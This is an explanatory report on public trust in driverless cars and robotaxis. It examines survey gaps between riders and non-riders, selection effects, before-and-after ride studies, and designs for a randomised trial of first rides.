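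A similar design could settle the question about stop buttons. Researchers could randomly assign first-time riders to the same car with a stop button, with a screen explaining what the car is doing, with both, or with neither. Most riders would probably never press the button, and their rides would be the same as rides without one, so higher trust in the group with the button would have to come mostly from the feeling of control. Pedals would be harder to test on public roads, because a nervous passenger could cause a crash by braking at the wrong moment.

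### How much of the distrust does control explain?

No study shows exactly how much distrust comes from being unable to take over, but this does not look like the main reason. A human driver's lead over a driverless car shrinks only from 64 points to 58 when the respondent is not the one driving. The older Americans interviewed by Siegfried and colleagues were also far more likely to want a proven safety record than an override. Only 8% of the British replies to Tennant and colleagues' open question concerned control in any sense.

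The broad form has better support, since having a little influence clearly changed people's choices in the forecasting experiments. It could explain a sizeable part of the preference for human drivers if passengers value being able to speak to them. Nobody seems to have measured how much of that preference would remain if a driverless car responded to spoken requests as readily as a good taxi driver.

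Surveys may also exaggerate the role of control because distrust itself makes people want it. An override is useful only if the car makes a mistake, the passenger notices in time and the passenger then does the right thing. Roughly, the harm it prevents is

chance of a mistake × chance that the passenger corrects it × harm the mistake would cause,

minus any harm from passengers who intervene when they shouldn't. For someone who thinks the car will almost never go wrong, the first term is close to zero and a brake pedal is worth little. For someone who expects it to fail on an ordinary street, the pedal looks essential. Both the 96% who wanted controls in 2015 and the Seoul rider who wanted a mechanical stop button may have been expressing doubts about the car's driving.

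Even a perfect safety record might not win over people who enjoy driving or who are uneasy as passengers no matter who is driving. Others will probably care less about being able to take over as they become convinced that the car can drive.

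## Why do riders trust driverless cars more than non-riders do?

Riders trust driverless cars far more than non-riders do, probably in part because people who already trusted the cars were more likely to ride in one. Riding probably also persuades some people to trust them, but a survey that measures both groups' trust only once can't show how many.

The gap in trust between riders and non-riders is large in each of the main comparisons. Bishop reports that in Pew's February 2026 survey, 40% of riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in a driverless car, compared with 5% of non-riders. *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala) describes a survey of 8,567 US adults from February and March 2026, about 7% of whom had ridden in one. Nearly 72% of those riders would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of everyone else. These figures are higher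 than Pew's at least partly because they include people who would be only "somewhat" comfortable.

J.D. Power's *Skepticism to Advocacy* (August 2024) found that 76% of people who had taken a robotaxi were confident about riding in a fully self-driving vehicle, compared with 20% of people nationally who had not. Among non-riders who had seen robotaxis operating in their own city, 34% were confident.

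J.D. Power has since prepared a 2026 edition that covers six cities and asks more about first rides, but it does not appear to have published the rider figures. It sells the data to robotaxi operators, carmakers, insurers and others, many of whom would like to hear that a ride makes people trust the cars. Its *Robotaxis vs. Rideshare Vehicles* presents the 2024 gap as confidence gained "after just one ride", although the 76% and the 20% come from different groups of people.

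In the San Francisco Bay Area, *Trust in the wild* (Guirado, Oum and colleagues) surveyed 376 robotaxi passengers and 435 pedestrians, cyclists and drivers who had not ridden in one. Of the passengers, 82% trusted the vehicles, about twice the share of non-passengers.

| Source | Favourable answer | Riders | Non-riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop | Extremely or very comfortable riding | 40% | 5% |
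| Batur and Pendyala | Somewhat or very comfortable riding alone | 72% | 21% |
| J.D. Power | Confident about riding | 76% | 20% nationally, 34% in robotaxi cities |
| Guirado and colleagues | Trust the vehicles | 82% | 43–45% |

Some people counted as riders in national surveys may never have been in a car without a driver. According to James, 10% of Americans told Gallup in October 2025 that they had ridden in a driverless car. Pew found half that share four months later. The number of people who have ever ridden in one can hardly have halved, so the difference must come from the surveys' samples or questions.

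### Three possible explanations

The simplest explanation is that riding builds trust. A passenger who has watched the car stop for pedestrians and change lanes safely has evidence that a non-rider lacks. People who already trusted the cars may also have been the ones who booked rides (a selection effect). A separate factor, such as youth, a high income, an interest in technology or living in San Francisco, could make a person both more trusting and more likely to ride. All three explanations could be true at once.

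Riders differ from non-riders in age, education, gender and income. Batur and Pendyala found that 12.8% of adults aged 25 to 44 had ridden, compared with 1.1% of those aged 65 and over. The share was 18.1% among people with graduate degrees and 3.1% among those with some college or an associate degree. It was also higher among men (10.2%) than women (4.1%), and higher in the highest-income households (12.6%) than in the lowest (3.4%).

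Many of the same traits are also associated with willingness to ride among people who have never done so. Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025) found that Americans' likelihood of trying a self-driving taxi differed by gender, age and where they lived. In YouGov's May 2026 poll, men, younger people and Westerners were the most willing.

Age, sex and income are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If comfort depended only on age, for example, riders as a group could be no more comfortable than the most comfortable age group. In YouGov's poll, at most 42% of any age, sex or income group wanted to ride, while 72% of riders told Batur and Pendyala they would be comfortable. The questions differ, and a young, well-paid man with a graduate degree is probably keener than any of these broad groups. Even so, much of the gap must come from attitudes these categories miss, where people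 live, or the ride itself.

Batur and Pendyala call riding experience the strongest predictor of comfort. This could be because riding makes people more comfortable, or because people who already feel comfortable are more likely to ride.

Riders' own accounts suggest that some trusted driverless cars before riding in one and others gained trust during the ride. For *Most Consumers Not Embracing Robotaxis in Their Community*, J.D. Power surveyed 408 people in Phoenix and San Francisco in July 2023 who had ridden in a robotaxi or seen one. Of the riders, 51% said their trust was already high and stayed high during a ride, 47% said they gained trust, and 2% said they lost it. These figures rely on memory, however. People often misremember their earlier opinions, and someone who enjoyed the ride may forget having been nervous.

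In the 2023 survey, nearly 60% of riders and nearly 60% of non-riders did not think a robotaxi drove any better than a human. So a passenger can be confident in the car without believing that it drives better than a person.

In Batur and Pendyala's survey, three in four Americans wanted to be able to take control if something went wrong, and riders were just as likely to want this as non-riders. That seems to conflict with the idea that people stop wanting an override once they trust the car. However, the phrase "if something goes wrong" makes people imagine that the car has already failed, and even a confident passenger might want a brake pedal then.

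### Could selection produce the whole gap?

Pew's figures allow a rough test. Out of every 1,000 adults, about 50 had ridden in a driverless car and 930 had not, with the rest unsure or giving no answer. The people who would be extremely or very comfortable, called "very comfortable" here for short, divide as follows:

- riders: 40% of 50 = 20 people
- non-riders: 5% of 930 = 46.5 people

Of the 66.5 people who were very comfortable, 20 (30%) had ridden in a driverless car, compared with 30 (about 3%) of the other 913.5. Very comfortable people were therefore about nine times as likely to have ridden in one as the others.

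Even if no ride had ever changed anyone's mind, Pew would still have found that 40% of riders and 5% of non-riders were very comfortable, provided that people who were already very comfortable were nine times as likely as others to take a ride. The same calculation with Batur and Pendyala's figures gives a ratio of about eight.

A ninefold difference is large but not implausible. Adults aged 25 to 44 were nearly 12 times as likely to have ridden as those aged 65 and over, and people's feelings about riding should affect their decision more directly than their age does. However, the age comparison leaves out everyone between 45 and 64, which makes the ratio look larger.

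Riding could also account for part of the gap by making people more comfortable. The next table shows how much more likely very comfortable people must have been to ride than other people, depending on how comfortable riders were before they rode. It assumes that non-riders' comfort stayed the same.

| Riders very comfortable before riding | Increase due to rides | How much more likely very comfortable people were to ride |
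|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35 points | No more likely |
| 10% | 30 points | 2 times |
| 20% | 20 points | 4 times |
| 30% | 10 points | 6 times |
| 40% | None | 9 times |

One reason to doubt the bottom row is that few Americans have had a chance to ride. If rides made nobody more comfortable, 30% of very comfortable people must have chosen to take one. Yet in May 2026, only 19% of Americans told YouGov that driverless taxis ran in their city or town. If very comfortable people were spread evenly across the country, fewer than 30% of them could have ridden near home, even if every one of them with a local service had used it. The figure could still reach 30% if many of them live in robotaxi cities, rode while travelling, or counted rides in other kinds of vehicle. Each of these probably happens to some extent, so limited access makes pure selection less likely but doesn't rule it out.

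Surveying the same people before a service opens in their city and again a year later could rule out the possibility that riders trust the cars more mainly because they were already comfortable with them. If very comfortable people were only twice as likely to ride, this prior comfort would explain about five points of the 35-point gap. Other influences, such as news about the cars, might still change riders' views more than non-riders'.

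A lottery for free rides would be a stronger test. Chance would decide who won, so winners and losers would start with the same attitudes on average, and a later difference between them would be due to winning a ride. The result would apply only to people willing to enter, which leaves out the 43% of Americans who told Pew they would be "not at all" comfortable. Studies that measure the same people before and after a first ride also avoid comparing different people.

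The flat national trend doesn't settle whether rides make people more comfortable, either. Only 5% of people have ridden in a driverless car, so even if rides caused the whole 35-point gap between riders and non-riders, they would have raised the national share of very comfortable people by less than two points. An effect that small could easily fail to show up in JD Power's index of comfort with fully automated vehicles, which was unchanged between 2024 and 2026.

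### Is seeing the cars enough?

Seeing robotaxis may build trust, which matters because many more people have seen one than have ridden in one. People who live near robotaxis tend to view them more favourably. In J.D. Power's 2024 study, non-riders who had seen the cars in their own city were 14 percentage points more likely to be confident than non-riders nationally.

Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* reports a similar difference from a survey of more than 3,000 US consumers. In areas that Waymo serves, 52% thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. Kothari attributes this gap to people seeing the cars for themselves. About 30% of parents in Waymo's areas would let a child under 18 ride in one, compared with 12% elsewhere.

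Seeing driverless cars may not be why non-riders in cities with robotaxis trust them more. Operators didn't choose their cities at random, and people in San Francisco or Austin may have been more open to new technology before robotaxis arrived. Guirado and colleagues found that 43% to 45% of Bay Area non-passengers trusted the vehicles, compared with 13% of Americans nationally, but they acknowledge that they could not rule out that more trusting people tend to live there. Kothari's figures for Waymo's areas also include some people who have ridden, whose favourable views would raise the average even if seeing the cars alone had no effect.

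Los Angeles provides some evidence that seeing the cars is not enough. Waymo's service there has been open to the public since November 2024, according to LAist, and the director of a local survey told LAist that they see the cars "everywhere" in their part of the county. USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* (2026) describes that survey, which questioned 1,280 Los Angeles County residents between February and May 2026. Only 5% had used a driverless ride-hailing service in the past year, while 28% had used one with a driver.

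Only 9% of the residents rated driverless vehicles "safe" or "very safe" from accidents and injuries, the lowest share for any form of transport. Ride-hailing with a driver scored 12%, though the difference could be chance, and the bus scored 19%. Even private cars scored only 27%, so the residents gave low safety ratings in general.

They had a better opinion of the cars as protection from other people. About 23% rated driverless vehicles safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for services such as Uber and Lyft. Almost all of the difference came from women, 21% of whom rated the driverless cars safe, compared with 13% for the services with a driver. A single question about "safety" would have combined these two judgements.

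These results show that a year or more of driverless cars on local streets can leave most people unconvinced. But without an earlier survey, we can't tell whether Angelenos have become more or less trusting since Waymo arrived. Even fewer might have rated the cars safe in 2023. Many residents may also rarely see one, because the service covers only part of a large county.

The survey is also consistent with the idea that riders select themselves. Younger adults and people with degrees were more likely to have used a driverless service, and the users closely resembled Uber and Lyft customers. Some people may have become riders because they already used ride-hailing apps, whatever they thought of the technology.

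People risk more by walking in front of a robotaxi than by watching one go by, because the car might fail to stop. Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, studied 33 people as they dealt with Level 4 vehicles at city intersections without traffic controls, in an area where robotaxis operate commercially. But a pedestrian mainly learns whether the car gives way, and learns little about how it handles a motorway or whether it will stop at the right door. People who come to trust robotaxis more as pedestrians may therefore not become more willing to ride in one.

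### What Chinese riders say their trust rests on

Interviews with riders can suggest how trust develops, but not how often it does. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people aged 19 to 29 who had used robotaxis in six Chinese cities. Some had taken a single ride, and one had taken more than 100.

Riders' reasons for taking a first trip often had little to do with trust. Many were curious, or a friend had suggested it, or it was cheap. One student in Wuhan recalled paying seven or eight yuan for a trip that might cost 30 by taxi. If low fares draw in people who are unsure about the technology, existing trust may have less influence on who rides in China than in the United States. No survey seems to have tested this.

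Several interviewees mentioned experience when discussing trust. The person with more than 100 rides had worried at first that the car would run out of power or lose its signal, and relaxed when neither happened. Another frequent rider had trusted the service from the first trip, having heard of no bad incidents. These accounts match the two main explanations for the gap, that riding builds trust and that people who already trust the cars are more likely to ride.

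Other interviewees based their trust on what governments and companies had done. One assumed that the government would only allow a service that met a certain standard. Another was reassured because companies had introduced the service city by city, with safety staff on board at first. Non-riders can know these things too, which may help explain why some people trust the cars before riding in one.

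Many people's trust depended on driving conditions. One rider trusted the cars more in sunshine, because rain might affect the sensors, and another avoided them in heavy traffic or around crowds of pedestrians. Companies sometimes suspend service in extreme weather. This may be the safe choice, but one technically minded rider saw it as giving up.

Riding did not remove every worry about control. One person who had taken two rides described feeling helpless because they could not intervene if something went wrong. Another, who had taken at least 20, watched the road more closely in a robotaxi than in a car with a driver. Some people evidently keep riding even though it still makes them uneasy, so the number of rides someone has taken is a poor measure of their trust.

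Deng and He recruited through social media and personal contacts and accepted only people who had ridden in the previous six months. This excluded anyone who had a bad first ride a year earlier and never went back. The interviews also can't show whether older riders, who may have grown up with less technology, would give the same reasons.

### Why a statistical model does not settle the cause

In *From Trial to Deployment*, a larger study from Wuhan, Cai and Wang (2026) tried to measure which attitudes lead people to choose robotaxis. They analysed 336 questionnaires collected in October 2024 and March 2025. About 66% of respondents agreed that robotaxis were safe, and about 77% agreed that seeing widespread use increased their trust. The researchers call the respondents "actual users" in the paper's summary, but only 60.1% had ridden in a robotaxi. They also handed out many of the questionnaires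 at robotaxi pick-up points, where they were likely to meet people who already liked the service.

Cai and Wang used structural equation modelling, which combines answers to related questions into a few underlying attitudes, then estimates how strongly each attitude predicts an outcome. Their outcome, "adoption behaviour", was the number of times a person ranked a robotaxi first in ten imagined journeys, rather than the number of trips they actually took. The times and fares for the imagined journeys came from real services.

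Two of the attitudes are hard to interpret. "Trust and policy support" combines belief in the cars' safety with support for government policy, and the question most closely tied to it is about public funding for robotaxis. "Cost sensitivity" depends mainly on whether people would keep using robotaxis if they cost the same as ordinary taxis or slightly more, so a high score seems to mean caring less about price, the opposite of what the name suggests.

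Cai and Wang's estimates are too uncertain to support their conclusion that cost sensitivity and the intention to use robotaxis had the strongest influence on adoption. The t-values for these two factors, which compare the size of an estimate with its uncertainty, are only 0.44 and 0.42. Researchers usually look for about 2 before they rule out chance. Trust had a negative coefficient, which would mean that more trusting people chose robotaxis less often, but estimates this uncertain are weak evidence for that.

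The model as a whole nevertheless fits the data well by the usual measures. A good fit means that the model reproduces the pattern of correlations among the answers. It doesn't show that the causes run in the direction the researchers assumed. Take a simple case with only two measurements, trust and riding, both put on a standard scale:

riding = b × trust + error

trust = b × riding + error

The first equation treats trust as the cause of riding, and the second treats riding as the cause of trust. Both imply the same correlation, b, so they fit the data equally well. Larger models can rule out some arrangements of causes, but several others usually fit just as well, and researchers have to choose between them on other grounds. Knowing how much each person trusted robotaxis before their first ride would help, but Cai and Wang's questionnaire recorded attitudes only once, after most respondents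 had ridden.

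## What happens to trust on a first ride?

Trust usually rises somewhat after a smooth first ride, at least among people who are willing to take one. In the most relevant study, average trust rose by about three-quarters of a point on a seven-point scale. Nobody appears to have shown that such gains last. In most of the other studies, someone on board could take over, so participants never had to trust the vehicle alone.

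These studies all questioned the same people before and after a ride, which avoids comparing riders with non-riders. The people who agreed to take part may still have been unusual.

### A first ride with nobody in the driver's seat

*An Exploration of Users’ Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, by Wang, Hu and colleagues, describes rides that 30 people took in Guangzhou, China, between October and December 2023. None had been in an automated vehicle before. They rode in commercial robotaxis run by the Chinese company Pony.ai for about 15 kilometres, or around 40 minutes, on public city roads. They were 20 men and 10 women aged 18 to 36, and 20 of them had a driving licence.

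Nobody sat in the driver's seat, and nobody on board had the job of taking over, so the ride was much closer to an ordinary robotaxi trip than the rides in earlier studies were. The participant sat in the back on the left, with one experimenter alongside and another in the front passenger seat. Having two calm experimenters on board may have made the car seem safer than it would to someone riding alone.

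Before the ride, participants rated six statements about trust from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Afterwards, they rated six matching statements. Four of these changed from predictions to reports, for instance from "I would feel safe" to "I felt safe". The other two, about whether the person would avoid the cars in complex traffic or terrible weather, kept the same wording.

Average trust rose by 0.74 points (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.13), about an eighth of the scale's range. Some of the rise may mean only that this ride went better than people expected, because most of the later statements were about the ride they had just taken. The researchers scheduled every ride outside rush hour, so passengers who felt safe might still not want to ride during it.

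The results for "willingness to pay" are less clear. Men's scores rose by 0.69 points, while women's showed no detectable change. Only one of the four statements was about using the service at a higher price than ordinary ride-hailing. The others were about using it, trying it, or choosing it when it was cheaper, so the score is closer to a measure of general willingness to ride. With ten women in the sample, the study could easily have missed a moderate rise among them. The researchers also tested many possible influences and dropped the weaker ones from their statistical model, which makes the remaining results look more certain than they are.

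Wang and colleagues found no sign that people used to driving find it harder to trust a car they can't control. Neither having a licence nor having used driver assistance made a detectable difference to trust, though the groups were again small. When the researchers analysed the 20 licence-holders separately, the rise in trust fell just short of the usual threshold for ruling out chance (p = 0.06), which could be because there were fewer people.

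### How trust moves during the ride

The follow-up paper *Exploring User Needs in Fully Driverless Robotaxis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports how first-time riders' trust changed during the trip, which two questionnaires can't show. The 30 riders spoke their thoughts aloud and rated their trust every two minutes. Trust rose over the ride for 11 of them, fluctuated for 16, stayed constant for two and fell for one.

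The two papers seem to describe largely the same rides. Both report 20 men and 10 women aged 18 to 36, the same operator, route length and ethics approval, and average ages that differ by less than a month. The second paper is best read as an explanation of the first result rather than independent confirmation. If the rides were the same, the people whose trust rose by 0.74 points had also rated their trust about 20 times during the ride, which ordinary passengers don't do.

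When their trust rose, riders most often credited cautious, smooth driving, such as keeping a safe distance and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists. Some were impressed that the car handled complicated traffic. The screen helped when it showed that the car had detected something, such as a small motorcycle, but more than half of the comments about the screen were negative. Some riders complained that it drew bicycles and tricycles the same way or updated late.

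Trust mostly fell when the car did something riders didn't expect. One rider lost trust because the car did not slow down going downhill, another because it made a lane change that seemed to make no sense. A third compared it to a novice driver because it stayed in the middle lane. Twelve people gave 26 such explanations between them, so even when trust rose over the whole trip, it often fell slightly several times along the way.

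A single ride can teach a passenger very little about how often driverless cars crash. Suppose a passenger can't decide whether robotaxis crash once in 1,000 trips or once in 100,000. The chance of a trip without a crash is 0.999 in the first case and 0.99999 in the second, so a safe arrival is only about 1.001 times as likely if the safer figure is correct. Passengers can, however, observe how the car brakes, gives way and changes lanes, and they seem to use this to judge how it would behave in an emergency.

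Trusting the car more did not always make people want to use it. Most of the riders who commented on its cautious driving liked that caution, but one said they might not choose the car when in a hurry, and another would use it only if they had time to spare.

### Earlier rides with somebody ready to take over

Most earlier studies also found that trust rose, but their cars had an override. In one of the best-known, published in 2018, Xu and colleagues took 300 students for rides on a closed test site in a Level 3 car, which needs a person ready to take over. Li, Shi and Li (2024) report in *Effect of riding experience on changing opinions toward connected and autonomous vehicle* that the rides significantly increased the students' trust.

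Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of ride experience on changing opinions toward autonomous vehicle safety*, questioned 166 people before and after a ride at a 2019 Florida conference on automated vehicles. Each group went twice round a course only about 200 metres long. The number who agreed or strongly agreed that the technology was safe rose from 72 (43%) before the ride to 131 (79%) afterwards. A human driver sat behind the wheel throughout, ready to take control. Many of the participants were transport specialists, and few people who have never ridden in a driverless vehicle would attend such a conference.

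The size of that shift is uncertain, because Li and colleagues used data from the same event and got a more mixed result. Of 159 people with complete questionnaires, 51 became more positive, 28 became more negative and 80 did not change. Yet in the earlier paper, the number who were neutral or disagreed fell from 94 to 35, so at least 59 people must have become more positive. The later analysis left out seven people, which is too few to explain the difference. Most likely, the two papers use answers to different questions. The car drove one lap using only its own sensors and another while communicating with a traffic light, and the later paper is about the communicating version.

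*Autonomous Shuttle Operating on Highways and Gravel Roads in Rural America* (Mason, Carney and Gaspar, 2022) reports on 85 people aged 65 and over who rode in a converted minibus in eastern Iowa for about 90 minutes, on roads ranging from gravel tracks to motorways. Their trust rose and their suspicion fell. Their intention to use such vehicles also rose, but this change was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing many questions at once.

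A safety driver kept both hands on the controls, as US regulators required, and did part of the driving. The automated system drove 58% of the route in the first phase of the project and 93% in the third. If people were responding to the system's driving, riders in the third phase should have gained more trust than those in the first. Mason and colleagues detected no such difference, although each phase had too few riders to rule one out. The questionnaire also described a vehicle that calls on its driver when it needs help, so the answers are weak evidence about trust in a car with an empty driver's seat.

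*Acceptance and Trust* (Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues, 2023) reports a German study in which 30 people drove a car with Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot for the first time. Drive Pilot is a Level 3 system that handles slow motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. Average trust rose from 4.84 to 6.12 on a seven-point scale. This gain is larger than the one in Guangzhou, but the comparison can't show whether having a steering wheel made the difference. The two studies used different questionnaires and very different groups, and the German drivers used the system for only a few minutes at a time, about five times each.

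The German drivers also rated how important their hands, feet and eyes were for controlling the system. All three ratings fell by about a point, with the rating for hands dropping from 5.80 to 4.70. This suggests that people may care less about the controls once they have seen a system work. However, these drivers could take over at any moment, which may have made it easier to care less about the controls. Perceived safety rose only from 4.43 to 4.70, which could be chance, and nine of the 30 said they had still felt a need to monitor the car.

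The closest older equivalent to a vehicle without an override is a shuttle in Dunedin, Florida, that had no steering wheel or pedals. *Impacts of Riding Comfort on the Attitudes of Riders, Drivers, and Pedestrians* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 161 people before and after they rode in it in summer 2022. The shuttle never exceeded 20 km/h, and an attendant was always on board to monitor it and switch it on and off.

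| Study | Riders and vehicle | Who could take over? | Change after the ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 30 first-time riders, robotaxi on city roads | Nobody in the driver's seat, but two experimenters on board | Trust up 0.74 points out of 7 |
| Xu and colleagues | 300 students, Level 3 car on a closed site | A person ready to take over | Trust up |
| Shi and colleagues | 166 conference visitors, test car on a 200-metre course | Driver behind the wheel | Share calling the technology safe up from 43% to 79% |
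| Mason and colleagues | 85 people aged 65 and over, minibus on rural roads | Driver with hands on the controls | Trust up, no clear change in intention to use |
| Schwindt-Drews and colleagues | 30 drivers, Level 3 car on a motorway | The participant | Trust up from 4.84 to 6.12 out of 7 |
| Long and colleagues | 161 riders, slow shuttle on a public road | Attendant, but no wheel or pedals | Depended on how the shuttle braked |

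### What a bad ride does

The best evidence that a poor ride can reduce people's confidence comes from the Dunedin shuttle. It often stopped sharply because of overtaking cars, pedestrians in the road, overhanging branches or a lost communication signal. A research assistant on board counted the abrupt stops, and Long and colleagues compared the counts with changes in how comfortable people felt about the shuttle.

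More abrupt stops went with more negative changes. The researchers used a logit model, in which each extra stop multiplies the odds of an outcome by a fixed amount. For a negative change in people's feelings as riders, they estimated that amount at about 7.3 (e^1.985, where 1.985 is the model's coefficient), although the uncertainty in the estimate allows anything from about 4 to 15.

Riders did not choose how often the shuttle braked, so this comparison is less open to selection effects than most. It still isn't an experiment, and busy traffic could have caused both the stops and the unease. Passengers on the same trip also experienced the same stops, so 161 riders provide less information than 161 separate rides would. Some people filled in the "before" questionnaire during the first few minutes of the ride, when they might already have felt the shuttle brake.

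During the study, another vehicle hit the shuttle from behind just after the shuttle braked abruptly. Nobody was hurt, but all four participants on board became more negative about riding in such shuttles and driving near them. The researchers left the crash out of their statistical models because four people are too few to show how much a minor crash typically reduces trust.

It is unclear which attitudes toward the shuttle abrupt braking damaged most. Long and colleagues concluded that it did the most damage to people's attitudes as drivers sharing the road with the shuttle, but their coefficient for drivers (0.635) was smaller than the one for riders (1.985). The two coefficients come from separate models and aren't strictly comparable.

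A sudden manoeuvre may reduce trust less when the passenger expects it. In Guangzhou, 11 of the 30 riders described sudden braking, steering or lane changes, often around lorries or street-cleaning vehicles. Some were startled, but two others said they expected such manoeuvres from a robotaxi and that their trust was unaffected. A warning alone doesn't seem to prevent a negative reaction, however. The Dunedin passengers knew in advance that the shuttle might brake sharply, and their attitudes still worsened when it did.

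None of these rides shows how a serious failure would affect trust. Wang and colleagues reported that every car in their Guangzhou study completed its trip without a failure, and they suggested later research on failures and solo rides. A robotaxi that stops in a live lane and waits ten minutes for help might reduce trust far more than a hard stop, but a quick and friendly response from support might limit the loss. Nobody seems to have measured either effect in first-time passengers.

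### Why the average gain may be misleading

Everyone in these studies had agreed to ride. In Iowa, for example, Mason and colleagues emailed 701 older adults and also advertised locally, and 235 people in all completed the first survey. The researchers then excluded anyone who would not feel comfortable riding with strangers and anyone with an anxiety disorder who had recently had a panic attack. They acknowledge that their sample probably missed people who were reluctant to ride.

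The Guangzhou group was also unusual. Thirteen of the 30 asked about technical details, and one wanted to know which of two mapping methods the car used. People who scored higher on openness, a personality trait that includes curiosity about new things, trusted the cars more. Such people are probably also quicker to volunteer. The existing studies can't show whether a ride would do less for people who would never have signed up, or more, because frightened people start with less trust and could gain more.

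These studies also had no control group. People who answer the same questions twice within an hour may change their answers for reasons other than the car's driving. They may be relieved that the trip is over or grateful to the researchers for an interesting outing, and they can easily guess which answer would please a team that studies automated vehicles. A comparison group that took the same trip in an ordinary taxi, with the same researchers and questions, would show how much trust rises without a driverless ride.

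Claims about which people gain the most trust need particular care. Long and colleagues found that people with high incomes and long commutes started out more negative and were more likely to become positive. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern among highly educated people. Rides may really improve these groups' attitudes, but people who give a low answer once tend to give a higher one the next time, even if nothing happens in between. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and a control group would reveal it.

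Surveys taken only after a ride are weaker still because they rely on memory. J.D. Power described the riders in its 2023 survey as early adopters of technology. Of these riders, 47% remembered gaining trust during a ride and only 2% remembered losing any. In the Florida conference data, where people recorded their opinions at the time, 28 of 159 (18%) became more negative. The groups and questions differ, but people may well forget small losses of trust when a ride ends safely.

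Some public trials have had even more favourable results. Shi and colleagues cite a shuttle pilot in Arlington, Texas, in which 99% of riders felt safe, and a bus trial in Minnesota, where 96% were positive about safety after riding. If nearly all the riders already felt that way before boarding, the rides may have changed few opinions.

### Do the gains last?

There is almost no direct evidence on how a first ride affects trust in the long run. Researchers in Guangzhou, Florida, Iowa and Germany last measured trust soon after the ride. They did not go back a month later to ask whether people still trusted the vehicles or had since paid for a ride themselves.

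The nearest evidence comes from people who drove a partially automated car. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* reports 22 drivers' trust before and after each of five drives. Average trust rose slightly during most drives and fell slightly between them, but it was clearly higher just before the fourth drive than just before the first.

If robotaxi passengers respond the same way, a questionnaire given right after a first ride would measure trust near its peak, and some of the gain would fade before the next trip. Several rides close together might build more lasting trust than one. Unlike robotaxi passengers, though, these drivers supervised the system and could correct it, which gave them an extra reason to feel more confident with practice.

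In the fifth drive the system failed, and average trust fell during the drive instead of rising. The series ended there, so it doesn't show whether the drivers' trust recovered. A robotaxi passenger who has had nine good rides may treat one bad ride as an exception, but someone whose first ride goes badly has no other rides to compare it with and may never take a second.

Riders also keep hearing about the cars from other people. Someone who rides in March and reads about a robotaxi crash in April might draw on the ride to defend the cars, or might lose any trust the ride had given them. A follow-up survey could tell these reactions apart if it also asked what people had heard since their ride.

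### A trial that would settle the matter

A randomised trial could show whether a first ride causes people to trust driverless vehicles. Researchers would start with a random sample of non-riders in a city with a robotaxi service, including people who say they would never get in, and record everyone's trust. Chance would then put each person into one of three groups:

- The first group would get a free robotaxi trip, alone or with their own companions, and no researcher in the car.
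- The second would get the same trip in a taxi with a human driver.
- The third would get no trip and simply answer the questions.

Comparing the first two groups would separate the effect of the driverless car from the pleasure of a free outing. Comparing the second and third would show how much the outing alone raises trust. Everyone would answer questions the next day, after a month and after six months. The questions would have to be worded identically each time and cover future rides, including rides in rain and heavy traffic.

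The trial should also record behaviour. With participants' permission, the operator could report who later paid for a robotaxi ride. Researchers could also offer everyone a free trip at the end of the study and let them choose between a robotaxi and a taxi with a driver.

Some people in the first group would refuse to ride. The researchers would have to keep them in that group for the main analysis, because removing them would leave a group keener to ride than the others and bring back the selection effect. The analysis would then measure the effect of *offering* the public a ride, which will be smaller than the effect a ride has on those who accept.

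Refusals also make the trial larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, each group needs roughly

n = 16 × (σ / δ)²

people, where δ is the effect and σ is how much individual changes vary (their standard deviation). The Guangzhou results suggest that σ is about 1.1 points. To detect half the gain found there, 0.37 points, each group would need about 140 people if everybody rode. If two in five refused, the average effect across the group would shrink to about 0.22 points, and each group would need about 390. That is 13 times the size of the Guangzhou study for one group alone, before allowing for people who drop out over six months.

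Researchers could not ethically stage a dangerous ride, but they could study poor ones by randomly assigning passengers to a gentler or brisker driving style, both within safe limits, and counting hard stops from the car's records. With enough rides, some would go wrong without being staged, and the follow-up surveys would show whether those passengers rode again.

No randomised trial of first rides in driverless cars appears to have been published. Feys, Rombaut and Vanhaverbeke (2021), in *Does a Test Ride Influence Attitude towards Autonomous Vehicles?*, measured attitudes before and after a test ride, but with only 27 people. They cite a 2016 randomised trial by Skippon and colleagues of how using an electric car affects drivers' willingness to consider having one, so the method is practical for vehicles. Free public rides could make a trial with driverless vehicles cheaper to run. *The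 free ride on an autonomous shuttle is not the point* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes thousands of passengers taking free trips on the transport company Grab's automated shuttles in Singapore. An operator with more applicants than seats could allocate the seats by lottery.

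## Does the distrust fit the safety record?

Non-riders trust driverless cars less than Waymo's crash record would justify, at least in the cities that record covers. Nobody can say whether this is true of other operators, because they don't publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Some reasons for caution, such as Waymo cars' repeated failure to wait for school buses, have little to do with average crash rates.

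### What people believe about crashes

In YouGov's May 2026 poll, 34% of Americans expected widespread driverless cars to increase the number of people killed or injured in traffic accidents, 21% expected a decrease, 16% expected no difference and 29% were not sure. More people thought driverless cars had become safer over the previous five years (38%) than thought they had become less safe (22%). But only 17% ticked "fewer accidents" as an advantage of a driverless taxi. People who thought an average human driver was safer to ride with today outnumbered those who thought a driverless car was safer by about nine to one.

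The answer about widespread use is a forecast covering every make of car and every kind of road, so today's crash figures can't prove it wrong. Researchers can check the belief about today's cars, though only for companies that publish enough data.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving their automated vehicles. Waymo also voluntarily publishes how many miles its cars drive without a human driver, which makes it possible to calculate a crash rate. That rate is harder to compare with people's because companies have had to report scrapes that a person would never mention to the police, while people leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

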